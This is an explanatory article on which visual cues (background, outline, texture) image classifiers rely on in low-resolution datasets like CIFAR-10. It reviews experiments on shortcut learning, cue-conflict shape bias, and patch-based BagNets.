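# Background, outline and texture as cues in low-resolution image classification

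## Small images, visual cues and how reliance on a cue is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list, such as "airplane" or "dog". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their own decision rules from labelled examples. The labels give only each photograph's category, so they don't determine which visual features the network uses. An airplane has a distinctive outline, a surface, a colour and, very often, a blue sky behind it, and a network that used only the sky would still classify many airplanes correctly.

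Researchers have argued for years about which of these cues trained networks depend on. One view is that background matters less in datasets of very small images, such as CIFAR-10, which leaves outline and texture as the main candidates.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. Its ten classes are six animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship, truck), with 6,000 photographs each. Krizhevsky's download page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, gives the split as 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images chosen at random from each class. The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks, which could pass for either automobiles or trucks, are excluded from both.

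The CIFAR-10 photographs come from a much larger collection, described by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman in *80 million tiny images*. They ran the non-abstract nouns of an English lexical database through seven image search engines for eight months, which left 79,302,017 pictures after they removed duplicates and blank images. They shrank each picture to 32 by 32 as it arrived, partly because their hardware could not store so many at full size and partly because people can still recognise a good deal in a picture that small. The search terms served as labels but were unreliable. Past the hundredth result or so, only about 44% of the pictures matched their noun. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, reports that he and his colleagues paid students to remove the wrong pictures for ten classes, following written rules on what to keep. The makers of the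 larger collection withdrew it in 2020 over derogatory category names and offensive images, in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), but CIFAR-10 stayed in circulation.

ImageNet is the usual benchmark for full-size photographs. In this literature, the name nearly always means the subset used in an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that this subset has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The classes are much finer than those of CIFAR-10, which has one class for dogs where ImageNet has 120 breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues encouraged their annotators to accept cluttered scenes and partly hidden objects. In the average class, one object takes up 35.8% of the picture's area. That area is measured using rectangular boxes, which include some background,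 and a box around an airplane includes a fair amount of sky.

ImageNet photographs vary in size, and the standard 224 by 224 pixels is the size of the network's input. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the widely used ResNet family of networks, He, Zhang and colleagues trained on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They rescaled each ImageNet photograph and cropped a random 224 by 224 square from it, while the CIFAR-10 inputs were 32 by 32.

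Shrinking a 224 by 224 image to 32 by 32 reduces it from 50,176 pixels to 1,024. Each 7 by 7 block becomes one pixel of a single colour, and any variation within the block is lost. An airplane 140 pixels long becomes 20 pixels long and can still look like an airplane. Stripes that repeat every 10 pixels blur into an even tone, because they would have to repeat about every 1.4 pixels in the small image, and a pixel grid needs at least two pixels per repeat to show them.

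### From pixels to a class score

Most of the networks in this debate are convolutional. Such a network slides small filters, typically 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it, using weights learned in training. The sum is high where the pixels match the filter's pattern, such as a dark-to-light edge, so the filter produces a map of where that pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own learned filters to these maps and responds to combinations of patterns. After many layers, the maps can show where something like a wheel or an ear appears.

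The last step turns maps into class scores. In the networks of He and colleagues it is an average over all positions followed by a weighted sum, so that the score for class $c$ is

$$s_c = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{k} w_{ck}\, f_k(p)$$

where $f_k(p)$ is the response of the final layer's filter $k$ at position $p$, $w_{ck}$ is the weight that links this filter to the class, and $b_c$ is a constant. For CIFAR-10 the final maps measure 8 by 8, so $N$ is 64. A function called softmax then converts the ten scores into probabilities that add up to one.

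Global average pooling gives positions over the sky the same weight as positions over the airplane, so the formula does not separate the object from its surroundings. The average also discards where in the final map a pattern occurred. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013), which proposed the method, presented this as an advantage because the score changes less when the object shifts within the frame.

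The network can register a whole outline, because each filter response depends on a patch of the original image that grows with every layer. In the 20-layer CIFAR-10 network of He and colleagues, the patch is 37 pixels across by the end of the second of three stages, which is wider than the image. The architecture therefore allows a late filter to respond to a complete silhouette, a bit of fur or the color blue, and only measurement can show which of these responses training produces.

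### The cues in one photograph

Take a photograph of a white airliner in flight, seen from the side against a blue sky with some cloud.

The background is every pixel that does not belong to the labelled object, here the sky and the cloud. The global outline is the overall silhouette, including the arrangement of parts, such as a long body with the wings partway along and the fin at the back. Painting the whole airplane black would leave this outline intact. Local shape means contours and parts visible within a small patch, such as the rounded nose or an engine under the wing. Cutting the photograph into large squares and shuffling them would destroy the global outline but keep much of the local shape.

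Texture is a fine, repeated surface pattern that a viewer can recognise without knowing where in the image it lies. Cat fur is a clear example. An airliner has little texture, perhaps the seams between its panels. Colour refers to which colours are present, such as the white of the airliner's paint and the blue of the sky, regardless of their arrangement.

These categories overlap because background is a region of the image, while the others are kinds of pattern that can occur in any region. Clouds in the background have texture, for example, and a network that responds to a patch of plain blue sky is using both background and colour. An outline is visible only where the object contrasts with what is behind it, so a white airplane in white fog has almost no visible outline.

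Definitions also differ between studies. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines shape to include both global and local contours, and texture to include fine surface detail and rapid local variation as well as repeated patterns. A network that recognises cats by the edge of an ear is shape-reliant under this definition, but the same network would not be under one that limits shape to the whole silhouette.

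### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link between an image feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of what makes the label true. For example, airplanes tend to have sky behind them, but an airplane in a hangar is still an airplane. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses such a feature, so it works on the benchmark but fails when the link no longer holds. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, observe that the literature uses "spurious" and "shortcut" almost interchangeably. The distinction is useful because a dataset can contain the correlation without every network trained on it learning the rule.

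An invented example shows why ordinary testing does not catch the problem. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 photographs of airplanes and 1,000 of trucks. Only sky appears behind 900 of the airplanes and 50 of the trucks, and the other 100 airplanes stand on tarmac. A rule that labels an image "airplane" if the background is only sky, and "truck" otherwise, gets 900 airplanes and 950 trucks right, an accuracy of 92.5%. The rule does about as well on a random test sample from the same collection, because the proportions are roughly the same and sky is still good evidence of an airplane. But on pictures from an airport's ground cameras, it labels every parked airplane a truck.

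The CIFAR-10 test set is a random sample of this kind. High accuracy on it is therefore compatible with a shortcut.

Texture, like background, can be a misleading cue. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's skin than like fur. A network that recognised cats by their fur would do well on most cat photographs but could fail on a photograph of this cat.

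### Available and used information

Much of the disagreement over cues comes from running together two different quantities. Available information is what a feature could reveal about the label. Used information is what a trained network's decision depends on. For a cue $C$ and a label $y$, one can write them as

$$\text{available}(C) = \max_{g}\,\Pr\big[g(C(x)) = y\big]$$

$$\text{used}(C) = \Pr\big[f(x) = y\big] - \Pr\big[f(x_{-C}) = y\big]$$

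In the first line, $C(x)$ is the image reduced to the cue alone and $g$ ranges over all possible classifiers, so the quantity is the best accuracy achievable from that cue. In the second line, $f$ is a particular trained network and $x_{-C}$ is the image with the cue removed or scrambled. The loss in accuracy measures how much the network relied on the cue.

In the airplane-and-truck example, a classifier could reach at least 92.5% accuracy from the background alone. A network trained on those photographs might still use only wings and wheels, and its accuracy would then not drop if the sky were turned green. How well the background predicts the label depends on the images, but how much a network relies on the background can differ by any amount between two networks trained on identical images. Showing that backgrounds predict the label therefore does not establish that any network relies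 on them, and a network that ignores backgrounds is not evidence that they are uninformative.

Hermann and colleagues use "predictivity" for how reliably a feature indicates the label, which is close to available information in the sense above. Their term "availability" instead refers to how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They treat the two as separate factors because predictivity alone does not determine which features a network will adopt. They also point out that some dependence on a correlated cue is statistically optimal, so they define bias as the network's reliance on a cue minus that of an ideal classifier.

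### Kinds of test

The simplest test for background is to cover the object and classify what is left. Training a new classifier on the covered images estimates how much information the background provides. Showing the covered images to a network already trained on ordinary photographs probes what that network uses, but the results are harder to interpret because the covered images are unlike those it was trained on.

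Experimenters can also swap backgrounds, for example by cutting out the airplane and pasting it onto a forest. If the network's prediction changes, it was either using the background or reacting to the pasting itself. Pasting the airplane onto the sky from a different airplane photograph helps to tell which.

Reliance on background can be measured without editing images by sorting the test images by background and comparing accuracy on airplanes against sky with accuracy on airplanes on tarmac. The sky rule above scores 92.5% overall and zero on the tarmac group. This comparison is limited because the groups may differ in more than background, since parked airplanes tend to be closer to the camera and seen from a lower angle.

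An attribution map estimates how much each pixel contributed to a network's decision. Adding up the contributions inside and outside the object shows roughly how much came from the object and how much from the background. The map shows where the evidence is, but not what kind it is. A bright patch along a wing could reflect the wing's contour, its colour or its contrast with the sky.

The best-known method for comparing reliance on shape and texture is the cue-conflict test, which uses images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the surface of a clock. The results are usually summarized as shape bias, the share of images classified by shape among those that the network assigns to either their shape class or their texture class. If a network assigns 30 out of 100 images to their shape class, 50 to their texture class and 20 to other classes,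 the 20 are excluded and its shape bias is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

Burgert and colleagues object that cue-conflict tests measure which cue determines a network's answer when shape and texture disagree. This need not be the cue the network depends on in ordinary photographs, where the two agree. One cue may determine the answer in a conflict only because it is more conspicuous. They favour suppression tests, which weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy falls. Blurring reduces texture, shuffling patches disrupts shape, and converting to greyscale removes colour. They express the result as accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals, so a fall from 90% to 45% gives 0.5.

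Blurring an image to suppress texture also softens contours, so it never separates the two cues cleanly. Suppression can also hide a network's reliance on a cue. If the network uses both outline and texture, and either would be enough, its accuracy may barely fall when an experimenter removes only one.

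## The case that backgrounds matter little in tiny images

The argument that backgrounds matter little in CIFAR-10 combines claims about the photographs with a claim about how networks behave. It has four premises, in a reconstruction that is no particular author's:

1. CIFAR-10's annotators kept photographs with one prominent object, so little background remains around it.
2. Shrinking a photograph to 32 by 32 pixels erases the small objects in a scene that a network could use as shortcuts in a large photograph.
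3. The ten classes are broad and share scenes, so a scene seldom singles out one class.
4. Networks rely on the background less when the object is large and central.

If all four claims are true, most of a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy must come from the object itself. Outline and texture would then be the main candidates, though the object's colour could also contribute. Only tests on trained networks can support the claim about large, central objects, because it concerns which information a classifier uses. The claims about single objects, lost detail and shared scenes concern what information the images contain.

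### One object per photograph

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) mentions one of the guidelines given to CIFAR-10's student labellers, that an image should not contain two objects of its class. Recht and colleagues followed the same guidelines to build a new test set of about 2,000 images that would match the old one as closely as possible. One of them took the role of the student labellers and picked about 9,000 candidates from the 80 million tiny images. Another took the role of the researchers and removed pictures that were unclear or broke the guidelines. They note that some of the criteria are subjective.

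A rule against images with more than one object partly supports the premise. It excludes herds of deer and full car parks, where each animal or car is likely to be small relative to its surroundings. But the rule limits the number of objects, not their size, so it still allows a single deer 6 pixels tall in a wide meadow.

Even a large object can still leave much of the image as background. Suppose an airplane in a 32-by-32-pixel photograph fits exactly into a box 24 pixels on each side. The box covers 576 of the 1,024 pixels, so 44% of the photograph lies outside it, and there is more sky inside the box around the wings. The box would have to be almost 29 pixels on each side for the area outside it to fall to a fifth of the photograph.

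CIFAR-10's objects also vary a good deal in size. *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011) reports what one person observed while sorting 400 of the photographs by hand. Birds appeared at many magnifications and angles, sometimes only in part, and some photographs of dogs and cats showed only the head. The premise holds well for a close-up of a cat's head but not for a distant bird.

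This premise also has nothing to do with resolution. An airplane that covers 40% of a 224 by 224 photograph still covers 40% of it at 32 by 32. If CIFAR-10 images have less background than ImageNet images, it must be because people selected different photographs. Torralba and colleagues point out that objects in web images already tend to be centred and fairly large, so some of this selection happened before anyone labelled or shrank the images. ImageNet's photographs show the same tendency.

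### What shrinking removes

The claim that low resolution removes detail is hard to dispute for small items. In a harbour photograph, for example, a striped life ring might hang on the quay beside a ship. At 224 by 224, the ring is 14 pixels wide, and a network can learn its shape and stripes from up to 196 pixels. If life rings appear mostly in photographs of ships, the network can use the ring as a shortcut. At 32 by 32, the ring is only 2 pixels wide, a block of four pixels that each average ring, stripe and quay, and the block could equally be a flower or a tail light.

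Large areas of background survive much better. If sky fills the top 112 rows of the full-size photograph, it fills the top 16 rows of the small one and it is still blue. Averaging can even make the colour of a region more uniform. Suppose the brightness of individual pixels in a lawn varies around the lawn's mean with standard deviation $\sigma$, and suppose for simplicity that the pixels vary independently. One pixel of the small image averages 49 of them, so its standard deviation is

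$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{49}} = \frac{\sigma}{7}$$

Neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other, so the true reduction is smaller. The small image also contains no information that the large one lacked, because a network could average the large image itself. Still, shrinking a photograph barely affects a rule such as "green in the lower half", while it makes a rule about life rings nearly useless.

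Torralba and colleagues tested how well people can recognise scenes in tiny images. Six participants sorted 585 colour photographs into 15 kinds of scene, including kitchens, coasts, forests and highways. The photographs were 8, 16, 32, 64 or 256 pixels on each side. At 32 by 32, accuracy was only 7% lower than at full resolution, with 1/64 of the pixels. Below 32 it dropped quickly. Six other participants did the same task in greyscale and needed around 64 by 64 pixels, so colour seems to make up for some of the missing detail.

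Torralba's *How many pixels make an image?* (2009) likewise concludes that people can still categorise scenes after a great loss of resolution. These findings seriously weaken the inference that losing the small objects in an image means losing the scene. They show that the information remains, at least for viewers with a lifetime's experience of such scenes, but not that a network trained on CIFAR-10 extracts it. The test photographs also showed whole scenes, whereas in CIFAR-10 an object such as a cat or a truck covers part of the view.

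Shrinking an image removes small background objects that hint at the label but keeps the broad arrangement of colour. How much this matters depends on which cue was more useful in full-size photographs. The loss could be large for a class like "volleyball", where a player or a net can suggest the label, but it is probably close to nothing for airplanes against the sky.

### Scenes that several classes share

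The sky, water and grass that remain recognizable at low resolution would still be of little use if every class appeared against them equally often. In CIFAR-10, airplanes and birds both appear against sky, automobiles and trucks on roads, and deer and horses on grass. A network given only the road therefore cannot tell an automobile from a truck.

Ruling out the other eight classes is nevertheless a large step. Take an invented dataset in which each of five scenes belongs to exactly two of ten equally common classes, and each of the two appears in it equally often. No scene singles out a class, just as the premise requires. A classifier that saw only the scene would be right half the time, against 10% for blind guessing. Measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, identifying one class out of ten takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. The scene supplies

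$$\log_2 10 - \log_2 2 = \log_2 5 \approx 2.3 \text{ bits}$$

or about 70% of the total. The object has to supply only the one remaining bit, perhaps from the difference between a wing with feathers and a wing with engines.

*Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* informally describes the same split in how cues are used. Its author found that squinting at a photograph was almost always enough to narrow the label to two or three classes, and guessed that algorithms then chose among them using a specific patch, such as fur or a pointy ear. Squinting blurs the object as well as its surroundings, so the narrowing can't all be credited to the background, but it does suggest that coarse colour and layout can rule out most classes.

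The breadth of classes is also a doubtful reason to expect them to share scenes. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, removed the labelled objects from ImageNet photographs and filled the gaps using an inpainting model, a network that generates plausible surroundings. A trained classifier still recognised some classes well from the resulting images, including volleyball, canoe, gondola and geyser. From the classes it recognised poorly, they picked nine dog breeds and the box turtle for a later experiment.

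That pattern supports the mechanism behind the premise, because dogs of different breeds sit on the same lawns and sofas, which therefore help little in identifying the breed. But it counts against applying the premise to CIFAR-10, which merges all the breeds into one class. Broad classes such as airplane, ship and frog differ more in their usual surroundings than two breeds of spaniel do. A sofa that doesn't help distinguish a Chihuahua from a Maltese may be quite good evidence that an image shows a dog or cat rather than a ship.

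The backgrounds in a class also depend on which examples of it the dataset contains. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 photograph back to its original search term and found that the most common term in the airplane class was "stealth bomber", with "stealth fighter" third. A class full of military aircraft may well have a different mix of sky and tarmac from one full of airliners at the gate. The ten class names are therefore not enough to tell how much the classes share backgrounds, and the backgrounds themselves have to be measured.

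### Large, central objects

*Corner Cases* directly tests the claim that networks rely less on the background when the object is large and central, though on ImageNet photographs. Fatima and colleagues built a dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, in which they controlled the object's size, position and background.

They cut out each object along its bounding box, the rectangle annotators drew around it. The inpainting model filled the hole, and they scaled the empty background to 224 by 224 pixels. They resized the object to 56, 84 or 112 pixels on each side, so that it covered 1/16, 9/64 or 1/4 of the image. They then pasted it in the centre or the top right corner, on either its own background or a randomly chosen one. The three sizes, two positions and two kinds of background gave twelve groups.

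Both kinds of background involve pasting, so pasted edges alone cannot explain a difference between them. The table gives results for centred objects with two convolutional networks, the 50-layer ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Base. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, their accuracy is 80.20% and 85.86%, respectively.

| Network | Object size | Own background | Random background | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
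| ResNet-50 | 56 × 56 | 45.79% | 11.83% | 33.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 84 × 84 | 62.19% | 23.37% | 38.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 112 × 112 | 72.43% | 55.85% | 16.58 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 56 × 56 | 59.62% | 20.15% | 39.47 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84 × 84 | 74.42% | 50.81% | 23.61 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 112 × 112 | 79.82% | 67.43% | 12.39 |

A change of background reduces accuracy far less when the object is large. ResNet-50 keeps 26% of the accuracy it had on the object's own background at 56 pixels, 38% at 84 and 77% at 112. ConvNeXt-Base keeps 34%, 68% and 84%. ResNet-50 loses slightly more points at 84 pixels than at 56, but its accuracy on the object's own background is lower at 56.

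Position matters much less than size, as Fatima and colleagues conclude. Moving a 112-pixel object from the centre to the corner of a random background lowers ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy from 67.43% to 60.92% and leaves ResNet-50's almost unchanged, at 55.62%. All five networks in their main comparison did worst on small objects in the corner of a random background, with accuracies from 1.3% to 15.0%. The evidence that a central position matters is therefore fairly thin compared with the strong evidence for size.

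However, a background with a strong link to another class often misleads a network even when the object takes up a quarter of the picture. In a second version of the dataset, Fatima and colleagues pasted the nine dog breeds and the box turtle onto backgrounds from classes that the classifier could recognise without the object, such as canoe and basketball. With the object in the centre at 112 pixels, ConvNeXt-Base fell from 83.2% on the original backgrounds to 45.4% on these, and ResNet-50 fell from 79.4% to 35.6%. Some CIFAR-10 objects surely fill more than a quarter of the frame, and the experiment did not test objects that large.

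The results also do little to separate CIFAR-10 from ImageNet, because ImageNet's objects are already large and central. Fatima and colleagues found that they fill about half the frame on average, more than the 35.8% that Russakovsky and colleagues reported for the average class. Both figures come from bounding boxes. If large, central objects lead a CIFAR-10 network to ignore the background, ImageNet networks should mostly ignore it too, unless CIFAR-10's objects are larger still. Even within ImageNet, classes with larger and more central objects only tended to have lower accuracy on the object-free pictures. Fatima and colleagues call the correlation "rather weak" and attribute its weakness to some classes being harder than others.

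Training also makes a large difference. When Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from all twelve groups, its accuracy on the smallest centred objects was 62.25% with their own background and 54.56% with a random one. The gap shrank from 34 points to fewer than 8, with no change in the size of the objects. Half of the fine-tuning images had random backgrounds, so the network could no longer rely on the scene. CIFAR-10's training photographs have no such correction, so a network can learn any link they contain between scene and label.

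### Share of the frame and number of pixels

When Fatima and colleagues made an object smaller in *Corner Cases*, they reduced both the share of the frame it filled and the number of pixels that depicted it. A 112-pixel square contains 12,544 pixels, while a 56-pixel square contains 3,136. The networks may have relied more on the background because there was more of it, or because too few pixels remained to identify the object. This ambiguity matters more for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet.

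The difference between an object's share of the frame and its number of pixels hardly matters for full-size photographs, but for CIFAR-10 the two explanations lead to opposite predictions. If the share counts, a network should rely little on the background when a cat fills the image. If the number of pixels counts, the network should rely heavily on the background, because the same cat has at most 1,024 pixels, about a third as many as the smallest objects in *Corner Cases*. The pixel counts from *Corner Cases* don't carry over directly, because a network trained on 32 by 32 images has learned from poorly resolved objects all along. Still, the argument for ignoring backgrounds rests on the unstated assumption that only the share counts.

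Experiments on people suggest that resolution itself matters. Torralba and colleagues asked four people to say whether photographs from a standard test set contained a car. Each person judged between 200 and 400 photographs, reduced to 32 pixels on the shorter side. They missed around 10% of the cars but still did better than the best algorithms of the time, which had the full-resolution photographs. Participants could use the road as well as the car, so this result alone doesn't show which of them helped.

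Torralba and colleagues then cut out some of the smallest objects that people had named correctly in 32 by 32 scenes and showed them on their own. Nobody could identify them. They conclude that recognition within the scene was "almost entirely based on context". *How many pixels make an object* (2011), a blog post by xcorr about Torralba's 2009 paper, reproduces one example, a sink of about 8 by 4 pixels that an observer labelled correctly. Nobody had told the observers that they were looking at a bathroom, so they had to work out the scene and its contents together, from parts that were mostly unrecognisable alone.

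The sink example also weakens the claim that shrinking an image erases small objects. An object of 8 by 4 pixels in a 32 by 32 image would measure 56 by 28 in a 224 by 224 image, which is much larger than the life ring on the quay. Objects of this intermediate size can lose all their detail and still be identifiable from their surroundings.

Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) made a more systematic comparison in *Exploring Tiny Images*. They tested people and a computer program on photographs at about 320 pixels on the longer side and again at 32, showing the object alone, the surroundings alone, or both. In the surroundings-only test, which they call blind recognition, the viewer has to name a hidden object. They report that at low resolution, people could not recognise objects accurately from appearance alone but did so quite reliably with context. Blind recognition was roughly as accurate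 as recognition from appearance alone. At high resolution, the object's appearance was enough without context.

Their program divided each photograph into regions and scored possible labels for all regions jointly. The score combined each region's own texture, shape and colour with how often two labels occur together in the training photographs, and at what relative positions and sizes. A region above water, for example, became more likely to be labelled sky or a boat. In an earlier poster, Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2008) report that the program's accuracy fell from 91% at high resolution to 83% at low resolution on one collection, and from 93% to 86% on another. These losses are small for a hundredfold reduction in pixels. They conclude that context is most useful "when appearance information is weak".

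These photographs differ from CIFAR-10's in ways that make context more useful. They show whole scenes with about seven regions each, and the objects in them can be minute. In one low-resolution example, a face consists of 4 pixels, whereas a frog in CIFAR-10 might be 25 pixels wide. Parikh and colleagues contrast such scenes with datasets in which the object is centred and takes up much of the picture, which describes most of CIFAR-10 better. Their finding therefore applies most strongly to CIFAR-10's small, cropped or indistinct objects. Finding out how common those are would require examining CIFAR-10 itself, because experiments on scenes can't establish it.

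*Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* describes one person's attempt to label 400 photographs by hand, with about 94% accuracy. Sometimes a distinctive part such as a cat's ears settled the label, and at other times recognition was "purely based on context" and on overall cues such as colour. *Lessons learned* does not report how often each happened.

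## The case that networks classify by texture

Background aside, a network might recognise an object by its outline or by its surface. In the traditional account, it relies on shape, combining edges into parts such as wheels and windows and recognising a car from those parts. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) call this the shape hypothesis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They argue instead for a texture hypothesis, that textures matter more than global shapes when convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects.

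Their broad definition of texture covers any image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so one bottle is an object but a photograph packed with bottles is a texture. They define shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette.

Their first experiments removed one cue at a time. People and networks both recognised nearly all of the original photographs and did about as well on greyscale versions. On solid black silhouettes and drawings of the edges alone, the networks did much worse than people. This fits the texture hypothesis, but networks trained on photographs might fail on such images simply because they are unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues therefore turned to cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs.

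### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as airplane, bear, cat, clock and truck. They added 48 texture images, three per category. For animals, these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Manufactured objects often have no distinctive surface, so their textures were pictures filled with many copies of the object. The researchers kept only images that all four of the networks they were testing classified correctly, so any network that later failed to classify a cat by its shape had recognised the cat in the original photograph.

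To combine the two kinds of image, they used style transfer, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a picture until it meets two targets. Both targets use the filter responses of a trained network. For content, the response at each position should resemble the response to the object photograph. For style, pairs of filters should respond together about as often and as strongly as they do in the texture image. With $f_k(p)$ again standing for the response of filter $k$ at position $p$, the style target for filters $k$ and $l$ is

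$$G_{kl} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} f_k(p)\, f_l(p)$$

The sum runs over all positions, so $G_{kl}$ records which patterns occur together but not where they occur. Moving a patch of elephant skin from one corner to another barely changes $G_{kl}$. The combined picture keeps the layout of the cat's contours but has the texture of the elephant's skin. A ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat, and gave the combined picture a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant.

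Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category and so did not conflict. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told to choose the object they saw, with no mention of shape or texture.

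As a formula, shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where each $N$ counts the images that received that kind of answer. For example, one ResNet-50 chose the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%, so its shape bias is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%.

Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gives 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one that gives 80% and 20%. Papers also summarise the score differently. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same formula but reports the median over categories, so its results are not strictly comparable with scores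 calculated as a share of all images.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks, which date from 2012 to 2015, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Deeper, wider and more compact ImageNet networks also had a texture bias, as did one trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut object silhouettes out of texture images instead of using style transfer. The networks still had a texture bias, but a weaker one. Geirhos and colleagues consider these images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated in them.

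### Training on images with misleading texture

If networks favour texture because it predicts the labels in ImageNet, training them on images where it doesn't should change the preference. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by creating Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph has the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. An object's contours mostly survive, but its texture no longer predicts the label. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used for the cue-conflict images, so the network could not do well on the test just by learning the quirks of one method.

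A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22% after ordinary training and 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet. The architecture was the same in both cases, so a ResNet-50 does not have to classify by texture.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested each network on the other's images, using top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the five highest-scoring classes. The ImageNet network reached 92.9% on ordinary photographs but only 16.4% on stylized images. The stylized network reached 79.0% on stylized images and 82.6% on ordinary photographs, without fine-tuning on the latter. Its training had started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so part of the 82.6% may come from that earlier training. The result still suggests that ImageNet contains plenty of cues other than texture, even though ordinarily trained networks mostly follow texture when it conflicts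 with other cues.

Relying less on texture lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. The stylized network's top choice was correct on 60.18% of them, against 76.13% for the standard network. Training on both sets of images and then fine-tuning on ImageNet removed the loss and gave 76.72%. The stylized network was also more accurate than the standard one on images with noise, changed contrast and most other distortions, but less accurate on blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues credit its reliance on shape for this robustness. More varied training images could also account for some of it.

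### Networks that only see small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot use a global outline. They replaced many of the 3 by 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters, which cover a single position and so do not widen the patch of the image that later filters respond to. In the resulting networks, called BagNets, each final filter response depends on a patch of 9 by 9, 17 by 17 or 33 by 33 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

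A BagNet scores every patch for every class and averages the scores over the image. Ordinary ResNets also average over the image, but in a BagNet each filter response depends on only one small patch. The positions of the patches do not affect the result. Brendel and Bethge give the example that an image with five unconnected wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real one.

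Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets that Brendel and Bethge had trained on ImageNet, and trained their own on Stylized-ImageNet for comparison. The table gives top-5 accuracy when the training and test images come from the same dataset.

| Network | Patch size | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
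| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Brendel and Bethge themselves report slightly higher figures for ImageNet, with 80.5% for 17-pixel patches, about the level of AlexNet, and 87.6% for 33-pixel patches. Even a 33-pixel patch covers only 2.2% of the image. A network that uses only local evidence can therefore do well on ImageNet, but it does much worse once the paintings have replaced the original surfaces.

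Local features can be shapes as well as textures, however. Brendel and Bethge looked at which patches gave the strongest evidence for each class. The BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks, and for animals in general the eyes and legs mattered. These are all local shapes. For the tench, a fish that anglers are often photographed holding, the strongest evidence was often fingers against a greenish background. The fingers are a shortcut, and they count as background in the sense that they aren't part of the fish. In most of the examples, though, the BagNets gave little weight to scenery such as the forest behind a deer.

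BagNet accuracy measures available information, but it doesn't establish that an ordinary network, which can see the whole image, decides in the same way. Brendel and Bethge therefore ran further tests on standard networks. They used a texture-synthesis algorithm to scramble photographs, which preserved local patterns but not their global arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the scrambled images were very hard for people to recognize.

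In another test, they masked several patches, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the evidence lost by masking them all equals the sum of the individual losses, provided the patches are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated more, which suggests that they combine distant parts of the image more. VGG-16 therefore most resembles a bag of patches, and it also had the lowest shape bias of the four networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested.

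None of these patch sizes carries over directly to CIFAR-10. A 33-pixel patch would contain an entire CIFAR-10 image, and a patch covering the same share of the image as in the original work would be less than 5 pixels wide. Measuring how much local evidence CIFAR-10 images provide therefore requires patch classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

### Why texture might win

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks learn texture because it is enough for the task. If local patterns already identify most objects, training does little to make a network learn anything more. But networks could also rely on texture because it is easier for convolutional networks to learn.

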